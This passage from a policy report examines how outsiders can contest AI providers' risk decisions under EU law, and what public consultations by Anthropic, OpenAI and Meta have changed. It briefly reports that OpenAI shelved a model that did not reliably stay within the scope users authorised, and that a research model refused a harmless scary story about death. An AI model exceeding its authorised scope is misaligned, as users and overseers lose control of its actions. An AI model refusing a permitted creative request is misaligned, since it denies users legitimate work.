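If the letter persuaded the Commission, the group could get an effective remedy. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act.

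#### A national authority

Article 85 of the Act looks more generous. Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to "the relevant market surveillance authority", the national body that polices AI products (reproduced in Springlex, *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, 2024). The authority must take the complaint into account in its work.

National authorities cannot enforce the duties of model providers, but they can ask the Commission to use its powers when necessary for their own tasks. artificialintelligenceact.eu combines the two provisions. If the "relevant" authority is the one in the complainant's country, the group could complain there about the model, and the authority could pass the matter to the Commission.

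Nobody has confirmed this reading. The AI Office's complaint form, also based on Article 85, excludes complaints about models, which suggests that the Commission reads the article more narrowly. An authority would also have to explain how the provider's threshold affects its own work on AI products. The route is worth trying because a complaint takes little effort to file, but the authority could take it into account and do nothing more.

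Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a business or public body uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects them, such as refusing them a job. It does not help the group, because a voter who has talked to a chatbot has not been the subject of such a decision.

#### The scientific panel

The European Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, so a group that wants to challenge a company's risk decision could try to interest a member in its case.

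The group would have no right to a reply from that expert, who would then have to persuade other panel members. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of members to support an alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel. The Chair may ask for a hearing with outside stakeholders if at least three members support it, and the Commission must publish who took part and what they concluded. Such a hearing is the closest the AI Act comes to a public forum for the group's objection.

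Once the AI Office has received a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to act. If it decides not to, it closes the alert. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses to obtain information for the panel, but not when it closes an alert.

The panel is better qualified to judge the test than the threshold. Its members could show that the experiment was too short or that its participants did not resemble voters. But the 5% threshold is a political judgment about how much influence on an election is too much for a private company's product, and the Commission chose the members for their expertise and independence, not to represent voters.

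### The courts

The group could not ask the EU's own courts to annul the provider's decision, because these courts review the acts of EU institutions. It would have to challenge something the Commission had done or refused to do. People who challenge an individual decision that is not addressed to them must show that it concerns them directly and individually. The Court of Justice set a strict test for individual concern in 1963, when it turned away Plaumann, a German importer of clementines, because anyone could have entered the same trade.

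This test works against people who face a shared risk. In 2018, families from several European countries, Kenya and Fiji challenged the EU's climate targets as too weak. The Court rejected their case in 2021. It accepted that climate change may affect each person differently, but held that this did not single the families out in the way the test requires. By the same logic, a threat to a whole electorate does not give any individual voter standing.

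Legislators can relax the rules on who can challenge a decision. For example, under an EU regulation on access to justice in environmental matters, environmental organisations can ask an EU institution to reconsider certain decisions and can go to court if it refuses. The AI Act gives civil-society groups no similar right.

National courts can hear claims against a provider, but the claimant normally has to prove damage. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a company's fault had led to the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that Parliament and the Council were unlikely to agree on it.

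The withdrawal is a bigger loss for individual victims than for the election group, which has suffered no damage that a court could compensate. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under it for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a distorted election.

A representative action is more promising. An EU directive allows consumer organisations and other approved bodies to seek an injunction against a company that breaks any of a list of laws, which now includes the AI Act. This removes two of the main obstacles to suing over a diffuse risk, because the organisation does not have to prove that any consumer has suffered a loss or that the company was careless.

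The group would face several other obstacles. It would need approval from a member state, or a partner that has such approval. It would have to present the matter as a threat to consumers, which is easier to argue for people who use the chatbot than for voters who don't. A judge might also conclude that only the Commission can enforce a model provider's duties. Above all, the group would have to show that the provider broke the law, which would be difficult because the Act sets no limit on influence over voters.

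Smuha and Yeung argue in *The European Union's AI Act* that the Act delegates critical tasks to providers without adequate oversight or effective redress. The election group's case largely supports their claim about redress. The Commission has considerable power over models, but the group cannot make the Commission use it, and a court would have no fixed standard to apply.

### What users of platforms can do

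The Digital Services Act gives people much more opportunity to challenge a platform, especially over decisions about them. If a platform suspends a user's account, it must give reasons, and the user has at least six months to appeal to the platform for free. The user can also go to an independent dispute body, but its decisions do not bind the platform.

Users, and associations acting for them, can also complain to a national authority about any breach of the Act, including a failure to manage systemic risks. Both sides have a right to be heard and to learn how the case is progressing. Only the Commission enforces the duties on systemic risk, so the national authority cannot decide a complaint about them itself, but it can refer the matter to the Commission.

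Civil-society groups have successfully challenged companies' decisions. In 2024, several complained that LinkedIn let advertisers target people by the LinkedIn groups they belonged to, which can reveal sensitive facts such as political opinions. The European Commission asked LinkedIn for information, and the company removed the function. In October 2025, a few weeks before a national election, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom persuaded an Amsterdam court to order Meta to respect users' choice of a feed that is not based on profiling.

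Both cases relied on specific rules, one against advertising based on sensitive data and the other on users' choice of feed. Neither required anyone to decide how much risk to an election is acceptable. The rights to complain and to sue therefore seem to work best where legislators have already made the political choice.

Now that ChatGPT falls under the Digital Services Act, its users can complain to a national authority about how OpenAI manages the service's risks to elections. They do not get the rights of appeal that the Act gives only to platform users, because the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine.

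### Meta's Oversight Board

A company can also set up its own appeal body. The best-known example is the Oversight Board, which Facebook, now Meta, launched in 2020 to review its decisions on posts. Meta pays for the Board through a trust, so it cannot simply stop paying when it dislikes a ruling. Other advisory bodies have been less secure. Cohen and Suzor mention that Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after the company changed owners, and that Google abandoned an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members.

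Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The Board's annual report for 2021 records more than a million appeals and 20 decisions, 14 of which overturned Meta's. The Board is therefore willing to disagree with the company that funds it. But almost no appellants receive a ruling, although a decision on one post can influence how Meta treats similar ones.

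The Board has less power over the company's general policies. It can only make recommendations, and Meta has to respond to them publicly. When it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, it asked Facebook how the design of the news feed had affected the visibility of his posts, and Facebook declined to answer. In January 2025, Meta relaxed its rules on hateful content and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. The Board later criticised the company for making these changes hastily and without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights.

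An AI provider that copied this model would give the owner of a blocked account a good hearing. The election group would need a different body that accepted complaints from people with no personal grievance, had access to the unredacted test results, and could send a risk threshold back to the provider for reconsideration.

### Challenge from inside the company

Employees often know things that outsiders cannot find out, such as whether a provider ran its persuasion test ten times and reported only the lowest result. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously to the AI Office through its reporting tool. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the tool covers the duties of model providers, so an employee can use it to raise a matter that the general complaint form excludes.

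The AI Office promises to confirm receipt of a whistleblower's report within seven working days and to tell the whistleblower about any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. These people may go to the press if they have already reported the breach and the authority has taken no appropriate action, or if the public is in imminent danger.

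California's SB 53 protects a narrower group, employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the authorities or a superior about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Election manipulation does not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so the law would give little protection to an employee worried about the 10% threshold unless the company had violated its own published framework. More general California law also protects workers who report suspected illegal activity.

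In both places, whistleblower laws mainly protect reports of violations and serious dangers. An employee who reveals hidden test results therefore has a much stronger claim to protection than one who disagrees with the company because they think a lawful threshold is too high.

Employees can express such disagreements in public, as they did in July 2026 with the letter "Pacing the Frontier". In a letter, they can criticise a company's whole strategy without alleging that it has broken any law. But the company does not have to answer, and signatories may have less protection than whistleblowers.

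Employees have power mainly because a company cannot easily replace them. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used that power to restore a chief executive whom a board with a public-interest mission had dismissed. They may have been right, but their interests differ from the public's because many of them own shares in the company or hope to.

### Two decisions from 2026

Two recent decisions, one to loosen a commitment and one to hold back a product, show how these routes apply to real companies. We can ask whether outsiders had notice, reasons, a forum and a remedy in each case.

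#### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

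Anthropic argued that one company's pause achieves little if its competitors carry on, and may leave the least careful developers to set the pace. This is a serious argument, but it depends on how Anthropic would measure a significant lead and whether its rivals would continue, which outsiders might want to test.

The public could read the new policy, but no law required the company to give notice of the change before it took effect. Even SB 53 lets a company publish such a change afterwards.

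Critics had no outside forum in which to demand an answer. Anthropic has an unusual internal check, a trust that controls several seats on its board and is supposed to consider the public interest. The trust could question such a change, but the public has no right to bring a case before it.

They also had no obvious remedy. California can punish a company for violating its published framework, but Anthropic openly replaced a voluntary promise rather than breaking one. The AI Office could examine whether the new policy satisfies the AI Act, but a civil-society group would have no more power to start that examination than the election monitor in the example.

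#### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), which relied on Wall Street Journal reporting.

Many people will welcome OpenAI's decision to keep the model off the market, but outsiders, who learned of it from the press, could contest it even less than Anthropic's decision. A medical researcher who had hoped to use the model, for example, might think that OpenAI could have released a restricted version safely. The researcher would have no authority to turn to, because complaints under the AI Act concern infringements, and withholding a model does not infringe the Act. Even a business that builds products on OpenAI's models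 would have no grounds for a complaint.

Some of this difference is justified. A company can usually correct excessive caution by releasing the model later, but it may be unable to undo the harm from a release. People also have no general right to buy a product that its maker does not want to sell. The argument for a legal remedy is therefore much weaker here than in the election case.

The argument for giving reasons is almost as strong. Delaying a model can deprive patients of a treatment or leave hospitals without a tool for finding weaknesses in their software. From a brief account of the tests, the people affected cannot judge whether the delay was justified, or whether the company would apply the same standard to a model it urgently needed to sell.

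## Where can the public take part in the legal process?

Complaints, lawsuits and leaks usually come after a company has decided. Outsiders can achieve more earlier, while companies, officials and experts are still working out what the law's open terms mean. The election monitors in the example above had little to rely on because the Code of Practice lets each provider set its own threshold for manipulation. Their best chance to change that came while experts were drafting the Code.

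Correia de Carvalho (2025), in *It will be what we want it to be*, argues that EU law already promises outsiders a part in such work. He reads the Digital Services Act and the AI Act together, as one set of rules for the AI systems of large platforms, and finds three commitments in them:

- Systemic risks should be understood sociotechnically.
- The methods for managing them should fit the context.
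- Civil society should take an active part in identifying and reducing them.

"Civil society" here covers campaign groups, researchers, journalists, unions and representatives of affected communities, but not firms that sell services to platforms or governments. Correia de Carvalho presents the commitments as the law's way of addressing two familiar concerns: that companies have too much discretion, and that risk assessment predicts poorly when a harm is hard to quantify. On this reading, outsiders as well as companies can make use of vague terms such as "civic discourse".

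The recital of the Digital Services Act on consulting affected groups supports the general direction of his argument, but a recital only helps to interpret a law and cannot create a duty by itself. Correia de Carvalho also finds the mechanisms for participation especially unclear. A company that offers a model but no large platform or search engine comes only under the AI Act, which has fewer ways for the public to take part.

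In *Making systemic risk assessments work*, Eder (2024) proposes a larger role for civil society. He thinks the Commission should run a procedure, which he calls a "virtuous loop", through which civil society refines the standards for online speech over time. The Commission should not define the substance of those standards itself, because guarantees of free expression bind it directly. This would keep the executive out of decisions about lawful speech. However, civil society organisations are unelected too, so the proposal would not satisfy Palumbo, who thinks such choices belong to the legislature.

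### Six routes and who has to answer

Correia de Carvalho maps formal places of participation, such as official consultations, and informal ones, such as press campaigns. He sorts them by how they are organised, why civil society is there, what expertise they seek and who takes part. Vergnolle (2023) had already noted in *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* that the Act's references to civil society are scattered across topics including access to data, the representation of users and the drafting of codes of conduct.

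For *Who speaks and who is heard?* (2026), Correia de Carvalho and Griffin took an early version of the map to a workshop in Paris in April 2025 to find out which routes people use. The 14 participants included digital rights groups, researchers, an investigative journalist and an organiser of content moderators, the workers who review posts. In small groups, they sorted cards describing the routes into "useful", "not useful" and "unsure". Correia de Carvalho and a colleague also conducted 21 interviews.

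The table shows the six routes that emerged as most important, what each mainly calls for, and whether the law obliges anyone to respond.

| Route | Expertise it calls for | Must anyone answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing research | Evidence of harm, preferably in figures | No |
| Lobbying platforms | Knowledge of affected groups, ideas for safeguards | No |
| Lobbying regulators and answering consultations | Evidence on whether platforms comply, policy advice | Not to each contributor |
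| Complaining to a regulator | Evidence of a breach | Yes, the authority must handle the complaint |
| Going to court | Legal skill and a sufficiently precise rule | Yes, the court must rule on an admissible claim |
| Campaigning in the media | Cases that journalists and readers understand | No |

Only two routes guarantee a response, and both are available only when the law has been broken. Someone whose only complaint is that a company or regulator has the wrong priorities has to use the other routes.

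Participants considered lobbying platforms the least useful route. They reported that companies often sent junior or communications staff to public events, and that companies accepted research without telling the researchers what they had done with it. Some participants still went to these events because they could pick up information there.

Opinions of the Commission varied more. Two interviewees praised its engagement, and others thought any regulator consulting so many groups would disappoint some of them. Several participants never learned whether the Commission had used their submissions, and one suspected it of picking the research that suited its plans. Watolla found a similar lack of explanation in the European Board's first risk report. The Board wrote that it had chosen contributions from civil society and academia for their "relevance and quality", which does not explain why it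 left out a particular group's work.

The study is small, covers mainly online hate and harassment, and relies on participants' accounts of their experience. It cannot measure their influence, but it shows that people can have many opportunities to give their views and still not know whether anyone has considered them.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

For general-purpose models, the public's largest opportunity to take part so far was the drafting of the Code of Practice. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other businesses "may support the process".

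The AI Office called for participants in July 2024 and ran a public consultation, which drew about 430 responses. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations joined the process, which opened with an online plenary on 30 September. They divided into four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it internally. Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text.

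The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. After each draft, participants could send written comments and discuss the text in online meetings. They had two weeks to comment on the first draft. A company with a legal department can meet that deadline, but a small charity may have to drop other work to do so.

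Providers also attended separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission explained that the Code would apply to providers, and said that all participants would be able to read the minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, objected in April 2025 that the workshops gave the largest technology companies privileged access, while other participants mostly had to make their points in large online meetings.

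The Commission had practical reasons for the workshops, since the chairs needed to know which tests and safeguards were feasible, and a voluntary code achieves little if no provider signs it. But providers could refuse to sign, as Meta eventually did, and this gave them bargaining power that nobody else in the process had.

The drafting process affected whether providers had to address risks to fundamental rights. The first draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that providers had to address. The third draft moved it, with other risks to fundamental rights, to the list for "potential consideration" that Carey criticised. A legal argument for the change is that the Act defines systemic risks as specific to the most capable models, and less capable models can also discriminate.

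The change provoked protests. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission to say that the Code should not make it voluntary to assess risks to rights and democracy. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the talks, complaining that the draft did not protect people's access to reliable information.

The final Code restored a duty to consider fundamental rights but did not make discrimination a compulsory category again. The timing suggests that the protests had some effect, though the chairs were receiving comments from many sides. If so, the legislators probably deserve part of the credit, because they could say with some authority what they had meant the Act to cover.

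The companies that signed the Code continue to discuss it regularly in a Signatory Taskforce, whose fourth meeting dealt partly with the Safety and Security chapter, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* page. Civil society has no equivalent forum devoted to the Code.

### Technical standards

The Code is meant to serve until a European standard for general-purpose models exists. For high-risk AI systems, two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are already writing standards through a joint committee. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has requested and formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. A company may use another method but then has to justify it, so most are likely to follow the standard.

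A technical standard can contain a political choice. For example, a standard for recruitment software might set how much more often the software may reject older applicants than younger ones before the developer must change it. A statistician can measure the gap, but the acceptable gap depends on how much weight the drafters give to equal treatment.

Companies supply most of the people who make such choices. According to *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, over half of the joint committee's members represent corporate interests, including Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) adds that civil society organisations and academics often have only observer status. Meetings require a lot of time and technical knowledge, and a large company can pay an engineer to attend them for years.

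The rules on participation are too weak to correct this. National standards bodies must "encourage and facilitate" access, and under the AI Act participants "shall seek" a balanced representation of interests. Berendt and colleagues consider neither rule binding enough to guarantee balance. The Commission also requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was in force, so it did not have to follow the Act's rules on consultation.

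Public control is also limited at the end of the process. The Commission decides whether to recognise a finished standard. Parliament and the member states can object, but Berendt and colleagues point out that they have no veto. The Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, but this has not reassured critics who want the Court to review the standards' content.

Delegation to experts can be democratic. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* mentions central banks as a precedent and asks whether the experts are independent of vested interests, reason soundly from a wide range of expertise, and leave enough room for democratic control. The committee does poorly on independence, since many of its members work for companies that will have to follow the standards. A central banker would not be allowed to work for a commercial bank at the same time. But without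 the companies' engineers, the committee could write standards that developers cannot apply, which would leave the public unprotected. Paying consumer groups and academics to attend, and giving them votes, would address the imbalance without losing the engineers' knowledge.

### The AI Act's Advisory Forum

The AI Act also created a permanent body for outside advice, the Advisory Forum. Under Article 67, it advises the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states are represented. Its membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The Commission selected 174 members from more than 700 applications. They serve for two years alongside five permanent members, which include the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the standards organisations.

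The AI Act's Advisory Forum started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and 35 organisations and researchers demanded a timetable in April 2026, in EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026). The Commission appointed the members on 1 June 2026. By then, according to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), the Forum had missed the chance to contribute to guidelines on high-risk systems and to the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act.

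ECNL, a civil-liberties organisation with a staff member on the Forum, also criticises its composition. Only 36 of the 174 members, about 21%, represent organisations registered as non-profit. This is a rough measure of balance, because trade associations can be non-profits and the count may leave out university researchers. Even so, rights and consumer groups hold at most about a fifth of the seats, so it is hard to see how the Forum gives them equal weight with business.

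The Forum's more serious weakness is that it has little power to set its own agenda. It prepares opinions when the Board or the Commission requests them. It must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), and the Commission has to consult it before requesting a new standard. These rules don't require the Commission to explain why it has rejected the Forum's advice.

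The scientific panel can at least issue alerts on its own initiative, but its members serve in a personal capacity and have signed a declaration of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The AI Act thus gives individual experts more power over general-purpose models than it gives the body that is supposed to represent different interests.

The Forum could still become useful. It first met in June 2026, and its members adopt their own rules of procedure. If they agreed to publish minority opinions, for example, outsiders could see where business and civil society disagreed, and the Commission would find it harder to present one side's view as a consensus.

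### Who can afford to take part

Inviting everyone to take part favours those with the means to do so. Griffin (2025), in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, divides the people who decide what counts as a systemic risk into platforms, public authorities and outside groups such as auditors, consultants, campaigners, academics and the media. Their influence depends on their power and expertise, including money, connections and the ability to produce the kind of knowledge that officials trust.

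Disinformation shows how a risk gets onto the agenda. Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act do not mention it, although the recitals give it as an example. Yet it was the subject of the Commission's first guidelines on reducing systemic risk, and the Act's first official code of conduct, in February 2025, also deals with it. Researchers still disagree about how common disinformation is and how much it affects political views. Griffin attributes its prominence to years of work by experts in politics, universities, the media and civil society.

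Gender-based violence, by contrast, is in the text of Article 34. Even so, several people in the 2026 study complained that the Commission paid too little attention to online violence against women and trans people, despite ample evidence of it.

Correia de Carvalho and Griffin explain such differences with the philosopher Nancy Fraser's theory of justice, which distinguishes three obstacles to equal participation. Some groups lack money, for instance to travel to Brussels or analyse large amounts of data. Others are not included in the consultations, such as the content moderators' union, even though its members see harmful posts every day. And some groups attend but find that officials do not take their kind of knowledge seriously. The Commission told one interviewee that it did not want "anecdotal evidence", which disadvantages an organisation that records the experiences of a small minority.

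Many groups pool their resources in coalitions, but some participants found coalitions slow and worried that they suppress unusual views. Where a group is based also matters, because Germany's regulator has a standing advisory committee for civil society, while participants found some other national authorities much less receptive.

Weak groups can still put pressure on companies. Griffin uses the accounting scholar Michael Power's idea of "secondary" risk, the danger to an organisation itself if others judge that it has managed a risk badly. A campaign can turn a danger to the public into a danger to a company's reputation or a reason for a fine. But this works only if a regulator, a court or enough journalists take up the complaint, so connections still matter.

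Correia de Carvalho and Griffin recommend that regulators seek out and fund underrepresented groups, accept qualitative evidence, and consider how well a platform has involved civil society when judging its compliance. The last proposal would probably change the most, because a platform that ignores the groups it harms now risks mainly their disapproval, but would then also risk an adverse finding.

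### Asking people who belong to no organisation

Most people who could suffer from a systemic risk will never join a working group, but researchers have developed ways to consult them directly. In *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2026) propose a method built on imagined futures and provide a guidebook for officials. They see it as an addition to existing assessments, which they consider poor at anticipating how AI might affect different kinds of people.

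The same researchers had tried scenario writing in a 2024 study of personal chatbots. They asked 106 people in the United States to write a short story about how such chatbots might affect individuals and society, for better or worse, and to explain why those effects mattered to them. They then classified the effects and compared them with the writers' backgrounds and values. Different groups anticipated different effects, which suggests that a small team of similar experts would miss some of them.

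Particip-AI, a survey method that Jimin Mun and colleagues published in 2024, also asks people to weigh a decision. Its 295 participants suggested uses for AI, described the harms and benefits of developing them, considered what would happen if nobody did, and then judged whether someone should. Many of the suggested uses concerned personal life and society, whereas industry focuses on business. Participants' concerns included a loss of trust in institutions. Their view of what would be lost without a technology significantly influenced whether they thought it should be developed.

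Neither study can show that the harms people imagine are likely. Participants may draw on films and news stories, and few of them can judge whether a model could help to make a virus. The methods are best suited to identifying risks, the first step of the risk management cycle. For example, a provider that tests only whether its chatbot changes people's votes might learn from participants' stories that some voters would ask the chatbot where to vote, and could miss the election if its answer was wrong.

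Setting the threshold is harder. To help decide whether a 5% effect on voters is acceptable, participants would need to know how reliable the test is, what safeguards cost and which useful functions they would remove. The Particip-AI questions come closer to this kind of decision than story writing does, because they ask people to consider what would be lost by refusing a technology. But neither the AI Act nor the Code requires a provider to use either method, or to explain why if it asks the public and then disregards the answer.

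## What have public consultations run by AI companies changed?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each consulted about a thousand people or more on how chatbots should behave, although no law required it. Some of the answers have changed the rules for products at Anthropic and OpenAI. But the companies chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. None of the exercises described below let people set the threshold for a dangerous capability or decide whether a company should release a model.

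### Anthropic's public constitution

The best-documented consultation is one that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence AI. Anthropic trains its chatbot Claude partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles. During training, a model picks which of two answers to the same prompt better fits a principle, and Claude learns from these choices. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In the consultation, the two organisations tried out a constitution written by people outside the company.

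For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because others had submitted off-topic statements during trials. This probably made the answers more useful, but it excluded people who take no interest in AI, and a systemic risk could harm them just as much.

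#### How Polis finds agreement

The participants used Polis, an open-source program for large online consultations. The process had five steps.

1. **Collecting statements and votes.** The organisers wrote 21 statements to start with, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants could agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own for others to vote on. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
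2. **Moderating.** The organisers removed duplicates and statements that they considered nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant, which left 275.
3. **Grouping the voters.** The program placed people who had voted alike close together on a two-dimensional map and then divided the map into clusters. It found two groups, one almost twice as large as the other.
4. **Scoring.** For each statement, the program estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the shares. The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does.
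5. **Selecting.** The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score that got in was 0.723. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for training.

With two groups, a statement equally popular in both needs about 85% support in each to reach 0.723. The invented example below shows whom this rule protects. Of 1,000 voters, 600 are in group A and 400 are in group B. Fifty voters have a chronic illness, 30 in group A and 20 in group B. All 50 agree with the third statement and disagree with the fourth.

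| Statement: the AI should... | Agree in A | Agree in B | Score | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tell the truth | 570 (95%) | 380 (95%) | 0.90 | Yes |
| allow offensive opinions | 240 (40%) | 380 (95%) | 0.38 | No |
| discuss doses of medicines in detail | 420 (70%) | 280 (70%) | 0.49 | No |
| refer all medical questions to a doctor | 540 (90%) | 360 (90%) | 0.81 | Yes |

The statement on offensive opinions would have passed a simple majority vote with 62%, but the scoring rule blocked it because most of group A objected. The same rule would have let the smaller group block a statement that only the larger group wanted.

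The 50 patients get no such protection. They are spread over two large groups and hardly affect the percentages, so their proposal fails although 70% of voters support it, and the rule they all reject passes easily. If the program had treated them as a third group, the rule on medical questions would have scored zero. But it forms groups from the votes on all the statements, so people who share one serious concern and disagree about everything else will not become a group.

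*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, similarly calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority". In the real exercise, one of the organisers' opening statements asked the AI to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. That statement doesn't appear in the final constitution, although a principle on accessibility for disabled people does. For privacy reasons, Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, so their paper cannot show whether a particular minority rejected a principle that passed.

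#### What the public's rules did

The public's constitution had 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58, and they shared roughly half of their ideas. Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) took the limited overlap as a sign of how far Silicon Valley is from everyone else. That may be too strong, because Anthropic's staff are unlikely to have opposed many of the public's additions, such as choosing the "most creative" response.

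The researchers then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who talked to them noticed little difference. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model declined to give a view.

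The model also refused to tell a scary story about death, apparently because participants had approved a principle that favours the "least scary" response. They had voted on each principle separately, and nobody had asked them what they would give up for it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

They also had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on how to write such constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely trained models follow specific principles. A company could therefore adopt a public rule in good faith without knowing whether its model follows it.

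Both models were for research. The one documented effect on a product came in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that it had added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole constitution with a much longer text, which it treats as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. The company says that publishing the text lets people give useful feedback, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company expects the text to evolve. Commenting on a finished document gives the public less influence than the 2023 participants had, since they at least supplied the statements.

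### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI began in May 2023 by offering outsiders ten grants of $100,000 each to experiment with ways of collecting "democratic inputs to AI". It said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding. The programme led to a Collective Alignment team. OODA Loop reported that the team would build a system for collecting public input and "encoding" it into OpenAI's products.

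The team's main published exercise concerns the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive prompts and explained their choices. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, so that the researchers could see where participants' views differed from the document.

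People agreed with this model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure may overstate support for the Model Spec, because the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model interpreted the document.

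Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, with and without the help of AI, and sent them for internal review. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not check with participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. It lists this as a limitation of the study, along with the concern that a heavily automated process may not offer enough legitimacy.

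In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Community Forum with more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. Majorities thought it was acceptable for a chatbot to use past conversations and behave in a human-like way, as long as users knew. Meta treated the results as advice, and it is difficult to trace a particular product change to them.

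Meta had earlier worked on citizens' assemblies about climate misinformation. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) found few other public examples of participation at technology companies. OpenAI's work seems to be continuing. In a more recent account of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it is investing in "public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment".

### A chatbot's manners or a company's risks

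All these exercises dealt mainly with what a chatbot should say and how it should treat its users. These questions involve value judgements, and a chatbot's political answers can affect an election if enough people use it. But the exercises left out most of the decisions in the risk management cycle, such as how much help with a cyberattack is too much, or whether a model's benefits justify the remaining danger.

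Anthropic's exercise addressed catastrophe only through an instruction in the public's constitution, which tells the model to prefer the response that is "less likely to threaten humanity". This instruction does not limit what the company may build or sell, and participants who wanted such a limit would have had trouble proposing one. Anthropic's own account of the exercise, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports that the moderators removed a statement that people with a criminal record should not have access to AI. The decision made sense for the experiment, because a rule about who may use a product cannot train a chatbot, but it also shows how the choice of method can determine what the public may discuss.

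During its internal review, OpenAI weighed the public's preferences against a systemic risk, namely that more permissive rules could enable mass manipulation. Participants had judged one conversation at a time and had no reason to think about millions of them. This gave OpenAI grounds for not simply adopting their rankings, but it could have asked them about that risk. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt public proposals for the rules that rank highest in the Model Spec.

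In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with OpenAI on a consultation that came closer to a risk decision. About 1,000 Americans ranked the AI risks that concerned them. Such a ranking can help a company decide which harms to look for first, but it doesn't establish at what point a harm becomes unacceptable.

#### Letting the public attack the model

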